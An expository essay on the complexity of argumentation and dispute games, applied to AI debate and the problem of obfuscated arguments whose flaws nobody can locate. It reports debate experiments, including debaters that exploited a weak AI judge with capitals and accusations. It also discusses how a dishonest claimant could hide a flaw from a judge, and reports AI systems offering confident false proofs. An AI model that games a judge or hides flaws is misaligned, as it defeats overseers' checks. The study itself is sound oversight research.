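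Here the difficulty of deciding acceptance does coincide with the problem of a flaw no one can locate. The rules of long multiplication can be turned into a formula that has a solution exactly when RSA-2048 has a factor other than 1 and itself, and the translation turns that formula into a framework with a target *t*. The Miller–Rabin test shows that such a factor exists, so some admissible set contains *t*. A claimant who says that no admissible set contains *t* is therefore wrong, and both sides can know it. But even with every attack on record, the opponent can't feasibly refute the claim by naming the set, because that would reveal the factors.

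*Rejection in Abstract Argumentation* (Fichte, Hecher and colleagues, 2024) asks whether rejecting arguments is harder than accepting them, but it studies frameworks with an extra component, so its result doesn't show that rejection is harder in general. Each argument in these frameworks has a rejection condition, a formula or small logic program expressing objections to it. A set of arguments stands only if it satisfies the usual rule and the objections to its members can't all be true together. In the paper's example, the objection to writing a conference paper is that there is no deadline, and the objection to travelling to the conference is that there is one. These contradict each other, so the set containing both plans can stand.

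If the conditions involve only arguments in the framework, credulous acceptance under the admissible, complete and stable rules remains NP-complete. (A complete extension is an admissible set that contains everything it defends.) If the conditions also involve other facts, such as the deadline, the problem becomes Σ₂ᴾ-complete. With the most general logic programs that Fichte and colleagues consider, it reaches the third level of the polynomial hierarchy.

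With acceptance conditions, which a set must satisfy to stand, the problem remains in NP even when the conditions mention other facts, because a claimant can name the set and the facts that satisfy them in one statement. With a rejection condition, the claimant must name a set for which no choice of facts makes all the objections true. So the result compares two ways of adding conditions to a framework. In a plain framework, failing the credulous test is harder to prove than passing it but no harder to compute, because any program that decides whether an argument passes also decides whether it fails.

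### When the attack is missing

The treasurer's accounts show how one difficulty can arise without the other. The framework contains his argument *S* that the club made a surplus and, for each of the 3,000 entries, one argument that the entry is wrong and one that it is right. Each pair attack each other, and the argument that the entry is wrong also attacks *S*. This gives 6,001 arguments and 9,000 attacks.

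*S* stands if every entry is right and falls if any entry is wrong, so under the preferred rule it passes the credulous test and fails the skeptical one. Anyone can work this out in a moment, but refuting the accounts still takes 250 hours.

Once someone uses the receipt to add the missing attack on "entry 1,742 is right", the quick grounded method discards that argument, accepts "entry 1,742 is wrong" and rejects *S*. The hard part here is knowing what to add to the record, since what follows from it is easy to work out.

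An acceptance condition can represent a general suspicion. Suppose the judge requires any acceptable set to include at least one argument that an entry is wrong. Then no acceptable set contains *S*, and the accounts fail even though nobody knows which entry is wrong. According to Fichte and colleagues, a condition of this kind doesn't increase the complexity of a framework. But the judge would impose it only after accepting that the accounts contain a mistake, which is what the two sides disagree about.

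### Searching for an argument

Logic-based argumentation is a closer match because it starts from a knowledge base instead of a finished list of arguments. A knowledge base is a collection of statements that may contradict each other. An argument for a claim is a selection of these statements that is consistent, implies the claim and includes nothing superfluous.

*Parameterized Complexity of Logic-Based Argumentation in Schaefer's Framework* (2021) gives the example of a politician called Donald. One argument is that he is a public person, so people may publicise details of his private life, including that he plays golf. The counterargument is that he has just resigned from politics, so he is no longer a public person. To make that counterargument, an opponent first has to find the statements that support it.

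*Complexity Classifications for logic-based Argumentation* (Creignou, Egly and Schmidt, 2013) reports that Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud proved in 2003 that deciding whether a knowledge base contains an argument for a given claim is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. The question is whether there is a selection of statements from the knowledge base such that the claim is true in every situation where all the selected statements are true. A knowledge base of 40 statements has about a trillion selections, and testing whether a single selection implies the claim can itself be hard.

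Checking an argument that someone has already found is DP-complete. A DP question combines an NP question with a coNP question. Here the NP question is whether the statements are consistent and none is superfluous, and the coNP question is whether they imply the claim. So a judge limited to polynomial time can't always check the argument either.

The problem is closer to debate when it is restricted to Horn statements, which are plain facts, rules of the form "if this and that, then the other", and prohibitions of the form "these can't all be true". Creignou and colleagues point out that for these statements, checking an argument takes polynomial time but deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. There may then be a refutation that the judge could easily confirm but that the opponent has no efficient way to find.

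The difficulty in the Horn case comes from contradictions in the knowledge base. If the base is consistent, the opponent can use everything in it and quickly check whether it implies her claim. Otherwise, she has to decide what to leave out, and the number of possible selections becomes very large. A base that records what both sides of a dispute have said will usually contain contradictions.

This is a good model of the factoring example, where the rules of arithmetic already imply the answer and the opponent lacks only the computing power to derive it. It fits the treasurer's accounts badly, because his opponent needs information from a receipt that nobody has looked at yet, and she cannot deduce it from the existing statements.

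Creignou and colleagues also compare the search for an argument with abduction, the search for hypotheses that would explain an observation, as in medical diagnosis. In full propositional logic, each problem translates easily into the other. With abduction, the woman who runs the bar can immediately find a hypothesis for the missing money, since an error in any one of the 3,000 entries might account for it, but she needs to know which hypothesis is true.

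Dorothea Baumeister, Jörg Rothe and others have studied incomplete frameworks, which mark some arguments or attacks as uncertain. A completion decides whether each uncertain item is included. An argument is possibly acceptable if it passes the chosen test in at least one completion, and necessarily acceptable if it passes in all of them. For credulous acceptance, deciding whether an argument is possibly acceptable stays in NP, because a claimant can name both a completion and an admissible set containing the argument. Deciding whether it is necessarily acceptable has the form of Π₂ᴾ, because every completion needs its own admissible set.

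As an incomplete framework, the treasurer's case has 3,000 uncertain attacks on *S*. *S* stands in the one completion where none of the attacks is real and falls in all the others, so it is possibly but not necessarily acceptable. The members already knew this before they drew the framework. Incomplete frameworks can represent that an attack may exist, but in their basic form they don't include the five minutes it takes to find out or the order in which to check the entries.

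### Keeping debaters to easy cases

The simplest easy case is an acyclic framework, in which no chain of attacks leads from an argument back to itself. The grounded method then settles every argument, and all the rules give the same result.

Ordyniak and Szeider extend this to frameworks that become acyclic once *k* arguments are removed. Their algorithm finds those arguments, tries every way of marking them as in, out or undecided, and works out the consequences for the rest. There are 3^*k* ways to mark them, which is 59,049 for *k* = 10 and about 3.5 billion for *k* = 20. In the example with Ann and Ben, removing *x* and *y* is enough. In a framework built from a longer formula, *k* can be as large as the number of variables.

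Some other easy kinds of framework can become hard after a small change. A framework is bipartite if its arguments fall into two camps and no argument attacks another in its own camp. Deciding acceptance then takes polynomial time. Without *t*, the example with Ann and Ben is bipartite, with *x*, *y* and C2 in one camp and not-*x*, not-*y* and C1 in the other. Adding *t* means the framework is no longer bipartite, because both camps attack *t*. Ordyniak and Szeider prove that one such extra argument is enough to make acceptance intractable in general. Dvořák (2012), in *Exploring Σ^P_2/Π^P_2-hardness for Argumentation Problems with fixed distance to tractable classes*, shows that skeptical acceptance under the preferred rule is then already as hard as in unrestricted frameworks.

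Another approach uses treewidth, which measures how far a network is from being a tree. It is defined by covering the network with overlapping groups of arguments. Both arguments in any attack must appear together in some group, and the groups must themselves form a tree in which all the groups containing a given argument are connected. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, using the cover that makes this largest group as small as possible. A tree has a treewidth of 1.

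In *QBF as an Alternative to Courcelle's Theorem*, Lampis, Mengel and Mitsou (2018) give algorithms whose running time grows in proportion to the number of arguments if the treewidth *k* is fixed. The dependence on *k* is exponential for credulous acceptance, roughly 2^*k*, and doubly exponential for skeptical acceptance under the preferred rule, roughly 2^(2^*k*). Ignoring constants, a treewidth of 5 gives factors of 32 and about 4.3 billion. Lampis and colleagues also show that the doubly exponential growth is unavoidable if satisfiability takes exponential time. The constants also matter in practice. Fichte and colleagues (2018) warn that increasing the width by one can make such algorithms about ten times slower.

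A debate protocol could enforce some of these restrictions. A judge's computer can quickly check whether a framework is acyclic or bipartite, or whether its treewidth exceeds a fixed limit. If every argument belongs to one of two debaters and neither attacks their own arguments, the framework is bipartite. Enforcing such restrictions would stop a debater from winning by making the attacks between arguments so complicated that nobody can tell which arguments stand.

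It would not help with obfuscation. The treasurer's framework is bipartite and has a treewidth of 1. Barnes and Christiano's logic example is a tree of claims, and so is the list of intervals in the factoring debate. Each of these disputes already has one of the structures that are easiest to decide in the theory, and the opponent still can't find the flaw.

The protocol could restrict the language instead, so that opponents can always find the arguments they need. Creignou and colleagues classify a large family of logical languages and find that the search for an argument takes polynomial time in some, is NP-complete or coNP-complete in others, and is Σ₂ᴾ-complete in the rest. One easy case consists of Horn statements that all hold when every variable is false. Because these statements can never contradict each other, an opponent can safely use the whole knowledge base. But she also can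 never contradict the claimant, so a debate in that language would contain no attacks.

### Disputes without a last argument

Arguments in science and law can go on indefinitely, and some theorists model them with infinite frameworks. In *Complexity in Finitary Argumentation*, Andrews and San Mauro (2025) study finitary frameworks, in which each argument has only finitely many attackers, and also require that a program can list those attackers for any argument.

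In infinite frameworks without these restrictions, credulous acceptance can be so hard to decide that no finite computation gives useful evidence either way. With the restrictions, under the admissible, complete and stable rules, a finite search can always confirm that an argument fails, although no program can always decide whether an argument passes.

The search tries to build a defence by answering each attacker in every possible way. Each attacker has finitely many attackers, so there are finitely many options at every step. If every attempt fails, König's lemma guarantees that they all fail within finitely many steps, so the search stops. If one succeeds, the defence may need infinitely many arguments, and the search may run forever. In a finite framework, by contrast, it is acceptance that has short proofs.

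Xu and Luo (2026) explain in *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* why the grounded rule works the other way round. Every member of the grounded extension enters it after finitely many passes, so a search can confirm that an argument is in the extension but can't always confirm that it is out. An endless dispute could therefore have useful partial results, but the rule determines which verdict a judge can hope to confirm.

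All of this relies on the program that lists the attackers. Andrews and San Mauro's example of a finitary framework with no such program resembles an obfuscated argument more closely than anything else in this literature. Argument number *n* attacks argument number *m* exactly when program *m*, given its own number as input, stops after exactly *n* steps. Each argument has at most one attacker. Anyone can check a proposed attack by running program *m* for *n* steps. But no method can always tell whether an argument has an attacker, because such a method would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

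An opponent in that framework is looking for a single flaw that would be easy to confirm once found, but she doesn't know where it is or whether it exists. In the factoring debate, she at least knows that the flaw exists and that the search would eventually end. Andrews and San Mauro leave such frameworks out of their main results, and remark that including them could make some of the problems one level harder.

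### What the worst case leaves open

Completeness results describe how difficulty grows across a family of frameworks, so they are little help in judging how hard any one framework is. A framework with 30 arguments has about a billion possible sets of arguments, and a computer can check them all. Larger frameworks may have a structure that makes them easy. Ordyniak and Szeider doubt that real disputes fall exactly into the known easy kinds, but think some may come close.

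These results also don't show how often an algorithm will be slow. In *Computing Preferred Extensions in Abstract Argumentation*, Cerutti, Dunne and colleagues (2013) translated the search for preferred extensions into satisfiability problems and gave them to general-purpose solvers. Their method did significantly better than three leading programs on the large majority of test cases. Good engineering therefore helps even when the worst case is intractable, though comparing programs can't show how hard real disputes are.

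A dishonest claimant has to produce a hard case when he wants one, attach it to a false conclusion, and make it look like an honest argument. An NP-completeness proof doesn't give him a way to do any of this, since the hard cases it implies might be rare or look very odd. He also doesn't need an NP-complete problem. Most specialists doubt that factoring is NP-complete, yet anyone can create a number that nobody else can factor by multiplying two large random primes.

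## How long can a refutation be, and how hard is it to plan one?

An argumentation framework lists all the arguments and attacks at once, but people in a dispute make their arguments one at a time. Theorists can treat the dispute as a game and ask how many moves a refutation takes and how hard those moves are to choose. Either difficulty can protect or hinder a liar, depending on which side faces it.

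### Immediate response disputes

Dunne and Bench-Capon (2001), in *Two Party Immediate Response Disputes*, gave exact rules for a game that Vreeswijk and Prakken had described through examples. Both players know every argument and every attack in the framework. The claimant tries to build an admissible set around his claim, and the opponent tries to stop him. There are three kinds of move:

- Counter: a player attacks the argument that the other side has just made. The claimant can't use an argument that conflicts with the ones he is already defending, or one that would bring back a combination he has withdrawn. The opponent can't use an argument that his current ones attack.
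- Back up: if the opponent has no attack on his latest argument, she returns to the most recent earlier one that she can attack in a new way. He stays committed to everything he has said.
- Retract: if the claimant has no answer, he withdraws everything except his original claim, and the dispute starts again. He can't use the withdrawn combination a second time.

A player with no legal move loses, so the winner always moves last.

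In the club example, at least one of Ann and Ben must be at a meeting and at least one must be behind the bar. The claimant says that some plan works. The opponent objects that nobody is going, and the claimant answers that Ann goes. The opponent then returns to the original claim and objects that nobody is staying, and the claimant answers that Ben stays. The opponent has no objections left, so the claimant wins in four moves.

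If Ann and Ben always travel together, no plan works. The opponent now has two more objections, and the dispute can go like this:

| Round | Objections and answers | What the claimant withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Nobody is going." Ann goes. "Ann is going without Ben." Ben goes. "Nobody is staying." No answer. | Ann and Ben both go |
| 2 | "Nobody is going." Ben goes. "Ben is going without Ann." No answer. | Ben goes |
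| 3 | "Nobody is going." Ann goes. "Ann is going without Ben." No answer. | Ann goes |
| 4 | "Nobody is going." No answer. | nothing left to withdraw, so he loses |

In round 2 he can't reply that Ann goes too, because he has already withdrawn the plan in which both go. The dispute takes 15 moves, including the three retractions, and no other play could have ended it sooner.

Dunne and Bench-Capon prove that every finished dispute over the same argument has the same winner. So a claimant who picks a bad answer wastes time but doesn't lose the dispute because of it, and a liar can't win by playing cleverly. They also show that the shortest successful defence takes exactly two moves for each argument in the smallest suitable admissible set, not counting the claim itself.

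For the treasurer's accounts, that set contains 3,000 arguments of the form "this entry is right". The shortest defence therefore takes 6,000 moves, and the treasurer wins it because his opponent can only assert that each entry is wrong, and he can only reply that it is right. If the framework also contained the receipt for entry 1,742, she could beat him in five moves. She would say that the entry is wrong, he would say that it is right, and she would produce the receipt. He would have to retract, and when she repeated that the entry is wrong, he would have no reply.

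In the game, she knows about the receipt from the start. Dunne and Bench-Capon doubt that this is realistic for disputes between independent computer programs, which may each start with only part of the framework.

### Refutations that take exponentially many moves

The shortest successful defence takes at most two moves per argument in the framework, but even the shortest successful refutation can take vastly more. To show this, Dunne and Bench-Capon translated formulas into frameworks, as in the example with Ann and Ben. Refuting the claim that some plan works amounts to proving that the formula has no solution. They then compared the dispute with a proof in the sequent calculus, a system of logical rules that Gerhard Gentzen introduced in the 1930s.

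One of Gentzen's rules, called cut, lets you prove a lemma once and use it wherever it is needed. Gentzen showed that anything provable with cut is also provable without it, though the proof can be far longer. Alasdair Urquhart found formulas with *n* variables whose proofs grow polynomially in *n* if cut is allowed but exponentially if it isn't.

Dunne and Bench-Capon's main theorem turns any successful refutation into a proof without cut. For a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses that has no solution,

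length of the shortest cut-free proof ≤ moves in the shortest refutation + 2*n* + *m*

With Ann and Ben, *n* is 2 and *m* is 4, so the 15-move dispute guarantees a proof of at most 23 lines, and the one they write out has 12. The cut-free proofs of Urquhart's formulas are exponentially long, so the refutations must be too.

The 2001 report left open whether disputes might be even less efficient than cut-free proofs. The published version, which Dunne reprinted in *Formal Properties of Argumentation and Negotiation Frameworks* (2009), shows that the two are equivalent, in that the shortest refutation in either is at most polynomially longer than in the other.

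A false claim can therefore be easy to recognize as false and still take exponentially many moves to refute. Suppose the claimant says that 11 members can each have their own locker when there are only 10 lockers. Anyone can refute this by counting. But an immediate response dispute has no move for stating a general fact about numbers, so the opponent has to rule out one arrangement after another. Armin Haken proved that resolution, a stronger proof system than the cut-free one, needs exponentially long proofs for puzzles of this kind as the numbers grow, so the disputes are exponentially long too.

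A judge could settle the locker question much faster by asking the claimant to name an arrangement. The claimant would fail and lose. But this shortcut relies on the claimant being able to find an arrangement whenever one exists. If the puzzle had a solution that he couldn't find, he would lose even though he was right. In the long game, he would eventually win however badly he played, provided the judge let him finish.

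Few judges would sit through a very long refutation. If the judge stops an immediate response dispute early and rules for whoever moved last, a false claim stands whenever the claimant has just answered. A long refutation therefore puts the refuter at a disadvantage, even though she knows every argument and has unlimited computing power.

Changing the rules for retraction wouldn't help much. If a claimant had to withdraw only his latest arguments, for example, he would repeat fewer moves, but Dunne and Bench-Capon show that this would shorten disputes only by a polynomial factor. They ask what would make a protocol more powerful, and Gentzen's cut rule suggests letting players establish lemmas. But no protocol with easily checked moves is likely to settle every dispute in a polynomial number of moves, because such a protocol would imply that NP equals coNP.

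Some proofs that an argument is acceptable also depend on a refutation that may be exponentially long. In frameworks where every preferred extension is also stable, a player can show that an argument passes the skeptical test by adding a new argument that only the original attacks, then refuting the new one.

### Playing for time

A player who can't win may still want to delay losing. When the opponent backs up to an earlier argument, the rules stop her from reusing the objections that the claimant has answered since then, because Dunne and Bench-Capon see no use for them except in "prolonging a dispute, rather than winning it".

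The claimant has more room to stall. In one example, a claimant with a sound position picks the wrong answer to the first objection and has to retract it and start again, so the dispute takes eight moves instead of four. He made a mistake, but a claimant who knew his claim was indefensible could choose such answers deliberately.

He can't do this forever, because he can withdraw each combination of commitments only once. In a dispute about who goes to a meeting, he can be committed to each person going, to their staying, or to neither. With *n* people, he can retract at most 3^*n* − 1 times, which is 8 times for two people and 59,048 for ten. This is only an upper limit, and he may run out of answers much sooner, but it shows that a guarantee of an eventual result is little use to a judge with limited time.

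The opponent wants the shortest route to a win, but finding it is a separate problem from knowing that it exists. Dunne and Bench-Capon ask whether an algorithm could always find a refutation in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the framework and the length of the shortest refutation, and they leave the question open. Even such an algorithm would not help with the lockers, because the shortest refutation there is exponentially long.

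Dunne and Peter McBurney studied the similar question of what best to say next in a dialogue. According to Dunne's summary, they defined an optimal contribution exactly and related the difficulty of finding one to the choice of a variable in programs that solve logical formulas. These programs try the chosen variable as true and as false. A good choice can end the search quickly, while a bad one leaves two large searches. A debater faces much the same problem when choosing which point to press.

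### Arguments that a player keeps to himself

Real disputants rarely know everything the other side could say. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a murder case from earlier work by Satoh and Takahashi. The prosecutor says the accused's ID card was near the scene, and the accused says somebody had stolen it. Pressed further, he says he was at a certain facility at the time. The prosecutor replies that nobody can enter that facility without an ID card, so nobody could have stolen his. She could not attack the theft story until he gave this alibi.

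Their model has facts that both players know and rules for drawing conclusions. Some rules are shared, and each player also has private ones. If two conclusions conflict and neither has priority, the logic accepts neither. The proponent wants the shared rules to prove some statement, and the opponent wants them to prove its denial. At each turn, a player adds some private rules to the shared ones, and afterwards the shared rules must prove that player's side. A player who can't do this has to pass, and loses.

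Without private rules, the game would end in one move, because both players could work out what the rules prove in time proportional to the number of rules. With private rules, a player also has to decide how much to reveal, and revealing as much as possible can fail, as can revealing as little as possible.

Suppose Ann has booked the hall and wants to show that it is usable on Friday. If she mentions that the booking came through the youth club, Ben may know that youth club bookings end at six and use that against her. Suppose also that the heating broke down last week, and Ann knows that an engineer has repaired it. If she leaves out the repair, Ben can object that the hall has no heating, but she can answer him on her next turn. She can't take back the remark about the youth club. Under these turn rules, Ann can lose the game by saying too much, while leaving something out only uses up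 a turn.

Governatori and colleagues prove that choosing a move is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some selection of a player's private rules would make the shared rules prove that player's side. Each selection is quick to test, but no known method avoids an exponential search in every case. Their proof starts from a similar problem about what to leave out, in which an agent's intentions prevent it from meeting an obligation and it must give up some of them to meet that obligation without breaking any others.

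The result covers only the next move. A player who wants to plan the whole game also has to guess what the other side is holding back. Governatori and colleagues expect this to be even harder, but leave it for later work.

*Strategic Argumentation*, by Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, describes these disputes as competitive games in which each player tries to get the issue settled the way he or she prefers. Planning is equally hard for both sides, because each must choose what to reveal on each turn, whether or not its thesis is true. This difficulty matters only if the players have limited computing power, since an unlimited player could test every possible selection. The better-informed side doesn't necessarily win. In one of the paper's examples, a player can't prove her thesis if she reveals everything she knows, but she can if she holds one part back.

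A player can also hide his reason for arguing. Suppose a committee member proposes that the club buy its beer from a certain brewery because the beer is cheaper, and doesn't mention that his brother owns it. The beer really is cheaper, so an opponent who attacks his argument will fail. More computing power wouldn't help her, because nothing he has said implies that he has a brother. Any flaw is in his motive, and she would have to look for it outside the dispute.

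### Can hardness keep players honest?

If planning a game is hard, cheating at it may be hard too. Bartholdi and colleagues had already studied a similar idea in elections. They called a voting scheme resistant to manipulation if a voter would find it computationally too hard to work out which insincere vote would help.

In *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation* (2016), Michael Maher applied a similar test to disputes with private arguments. He considered espionage, in which a player finds out what the other side is holding back, and collusion, in which the two players secretly cooperate, as when a lawyer takes money to lose. Maher found that games judged by the grounded rule resist both. Under the stable rule, games resist espionage, but whether they resist collusion depends on what the players are trying to achieve. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (Maher,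 2020) identified corrupt behaviour that the first model had failed to detect. Under a strengthened model, games were resistant for every aim he had considered.

Stealing the other side's notes is therefore not enough to win. The cheater must still plan a winning sequence of moves, which is hard in the worst case. A designer would want this difficulty to fall on the cheater.

This protection depends on the cheat having limited computing power, and some disputes may be easy even if the worst case is hard. A player with 20 private arguments has only about a million selections to consider on each turn, and a computer can check them quickly. A single stolen document also sometimes shows the spy which argument will win. Cryptographers require a stronger guarantee, that the problem is hard nearly every time somebody sets it.

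Obfuscation leaves the hard work to the opponent. In the factoring debate, the dishonest claimant only has to list intervals, while the opponent has to find a factor. The claimant also chooses the question and how to break it down, so he can pick a case that is hard for the opponent, whereas a spy has to take whatever dispute he finds himself in.

The murder case also differs from an obfuscated argument because the accused knew that his story was false. The more he said, the more he gave away, so making him talk helped the prosecutor. The treasurer's opponent gains nothing by making him talk, because the treasurer doesn't know which entry is wrong. An obfuscated argument conceals its flaw even from the person making it, which a private argument can't do.

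The rules about who moves last make this worse for her. Under the rules of Governatori and colleagues, the opponent has to prove the opposite thesis, and casting doubt on the claim isn't enough. Suppose the treasurer has presented his accounts, and her only private argument is the bar's poor winter. If neither argument has priority over the other, adding hers would leave the matter undecided, which isn't a legal move, so she has to pass and he wins. Choosing a move is easy for her, since she has only one argument she could play, but she lacks the five-minute check that would show her which entry to attack.

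A designer who wants hardness to work against liars therefore has to make the claimant do something difficult before he can benefit. Prover-estimator debate does this, but it also makes the same demand of honest claimants with long, fragile proofs.

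## Do unlocatable flaws occur in practice?

The factoring example proves that an argument can contain a flaw nobody can find, and the physics debates of 2020 suggest that people can fail to find the flaw in a false argument even when they know the subject. Neither shows how often a capable opponent would fail on an ordinary question. Researchers have run many debate experiments since then, but they mostly measured how often the judge picked the right answer, which is a poor guide to whether the opponent could find the flaw.

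An experiment on obfuscation needs a claimant who defends a false answer with an argument too long for the opponent to check in full. The opponent must know the answer is false, because otherwise her failure to refute it may only mean she believed it. The researchers must also measure whether she could have found the flaw, separately from whether she convinced the judge.

Researchers can't tell from a judge's accuracy which disputes contained a flaw that nobody could find. Suppose the members of the treasurer's club reject his accounts because they trust the woman who runs the bar. Their verdict is correct, but nobody has found the bad entry. They could also reach the wrong verdict after she finds it, if they approve the accounts because he is the better speaker.

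### Debates about a text the judge can't see

The best-known experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage, while the judge saw only what they quoted from it.

Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Language-model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without it, while human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it.

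These are good results for debate, but neither experiment could have detected obfuscation. A debater who has read the passage usually knows an answer is wrong because of particular lines, which she can quote. Refuting the answer therefore takes her little more work than recognising that it is wrong.

Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where the debaters' only advantage over the judge was greater ability. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results on other tasks were mixed. The added tasks are closer to supervising a more capable system, but they were short, and Kenton and colleagues scored the judge's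 answers, not the opponent's search for a flaw.

### Debates in code, logic and mathematics

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also let the judge see everything the debaters saw, in tasks on code and logic. Debate helped only when the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge alone. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening stance, and rebuttals did not change the verdict. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), they added a mathematics task and reported that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

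The finding about the opening stance suggests that the judges benefited mainly from learning what the critic believed. A judge who relies on the critic's belief could do well even against obfuscated arguments, as long as the critic is honest. But a dishonest critic can take the same stance against a correct answer, so the judge needs to see a specific flaw to tell whether the critic is right.

Code is also an easier case than it looks. If the claim is only that a program works, a failing test refutes it, and a judge who can run the program doesn't need to know which line is wrong. The test doesn't identify that line, so the case still resembles the treasurer's accounts in that respect.

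*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to train a model. Alice answers a question, Bob criticises her answer, and in one version Alice replies. An AI judge's verdict becomes the training reward. With a deliberately weakened judge, each extra turn kept the verdicts more reliable during training and made the answers more accurate. But Bob could easily sway the judge, and Alice began to answer him with bold type, capital letters and accusations. Other researchers who trained debaters by reinforcement learning in 2026 also reported that answers became more accurate but debaters exploited the judge.

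This sort of exploitation makes the results hard to interpret as evidence about obfuscation. When a wrong answer wins, Bob may have failed to find the error, or he may have found it and still lost because of the capital letters. The researchers would have to compare his criticism with the actual error to tell which happened.

The prompts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assign each debater a statement and forbid conceding for all three rounds, so someone always defends a false statement. But three short rounds leave little room for a long decomposition. The title's contrast between humans and weaker AI models is also a reason not to assume that results with AI judges apply to people.

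Guan and Hou's experiment comes closest in its aims, as it set out to test whether prover-estimator debate resists obfuscation. They kept the debates shallow to save computing power. They acknowledge that they didn't build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. Their larger models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, didn't learn reliably. In a sample debate, the claimant's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the opponent gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

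Their measurements also don't fit well with their conclusion that the debaters learned to exploit the opponent's weaknesses, because the claimant's behaviour barely changed. The claimant couldn't yet break a claim into relevant subclaims, so its behaviour doesn't show whether a skilled claimant would hide a flaw.

### Errors that mathematicians missed

Mathematics is a more natural test, because mathematicians write long arguments in which one bad step can undermine the conclusion, and others spend years reading them.

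In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The hard case is an uncoloured region whose five neighbours already use all four colours. Kempe freed a colour by swapping two colours along a chain of connected regions, then swapping another pair along a second chain. Each swap is harmless on its own, but in 1890 Percy Heawood produced a map on which the two swaps interfere and give two neighbouring regions the same colour.

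Kempe's error went unnoticed for eleven years, but his argument wasn't obfuscated. The four-colour theorem is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer in 1976, and nobody was searching Kempe's proof for a flaw they knew must be there. The case does show that specialists can accept a proof for years without that being strong evidence that it is correct. The chance that readers would have found the flaw, called *D* in the earlier discussion of the burden of proof, was lower than people assumed.

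A proof that Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published around 1990 comes much closer to having an unlocatable flaw. In 1998, Carlos Simpson gave a counterexample to the theorem. Voevodsky recalled in a 2014 lecture, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, that Simpson couldn't show where the proof went wrong. So nobody could be sure whether the mistake was in the proof or in the counterexample, and Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until 2013.

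For fifteen years, one side had a good reason to reject the conclusion but couldn't point to the faulty step, and the other side saw no need to concede. The example is imperfect because Voevodsky didn't accept that the theorem was false, so he had little reason to search, and a determined search by several specialists might have found the mistake much sooner. But it shows that the situation can arise by accident, among experts, in a proof of ordinary length.

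It is hard to estimate from such cases how common the problem is, because they include only errors that somebody found. Mathematicians also tend to try to prove things they have good reason to believe, so most of their faulty proofs probably have true conclusions, whereas a debater may have to defend a false answer.

### The October 2026 manuscripts

AI systems have begun to produce faulty proofs in much larger numbers. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a test of ten unpublished research problems. The organisers found that AI systems confidently offered proofs for all ten, of which two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI also submitted attempts and at first thought six were probably right, but it later withdrew its claim to one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of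 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without experts. Confident false proofs are evidently common, but these failed once experts read them, so their flaws can't have been very well hidden.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of results. They came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Some had machine-checked proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that results without one might contain errors.

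The first errors in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts surfaced within a day of their release. A single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended, and OpenAI withdrew all three, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others for problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

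Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The argument was fragile in the way that worried Barnes and Christiano, since one wrong sign invalidated three papers, but someone still found the flaw quickly.

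At the end of November, Infobae still reported only three withdrawn papers. But many of the manuscripts are very hard to read, so people may not be reading the rest closely. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". If most readers give up like this, *D* is small, and a manuscript's survival is weak evidence that it is right.

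About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable. He also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and was most concerned about those without a Lean proof.

Even a complete count of the errors would not measure obfuscation. The manuscripts mostly address open problems, so a reader who finds no flaw usually has no independent reason to think the conclusion is false. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. If some of the failed attempts ended in a plausible proof of a claim that turned out to be false, they would be more useful for studying obfuscation than the successes, because researchers could see how much work it took to find each mistake.

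### Why a machine check finds the bad step

In a Lean proof, every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. A small program called the kernel checks each step, and the check fails at any step that doesn't follow, so finding an invalid step doesn't require knowing where to look.

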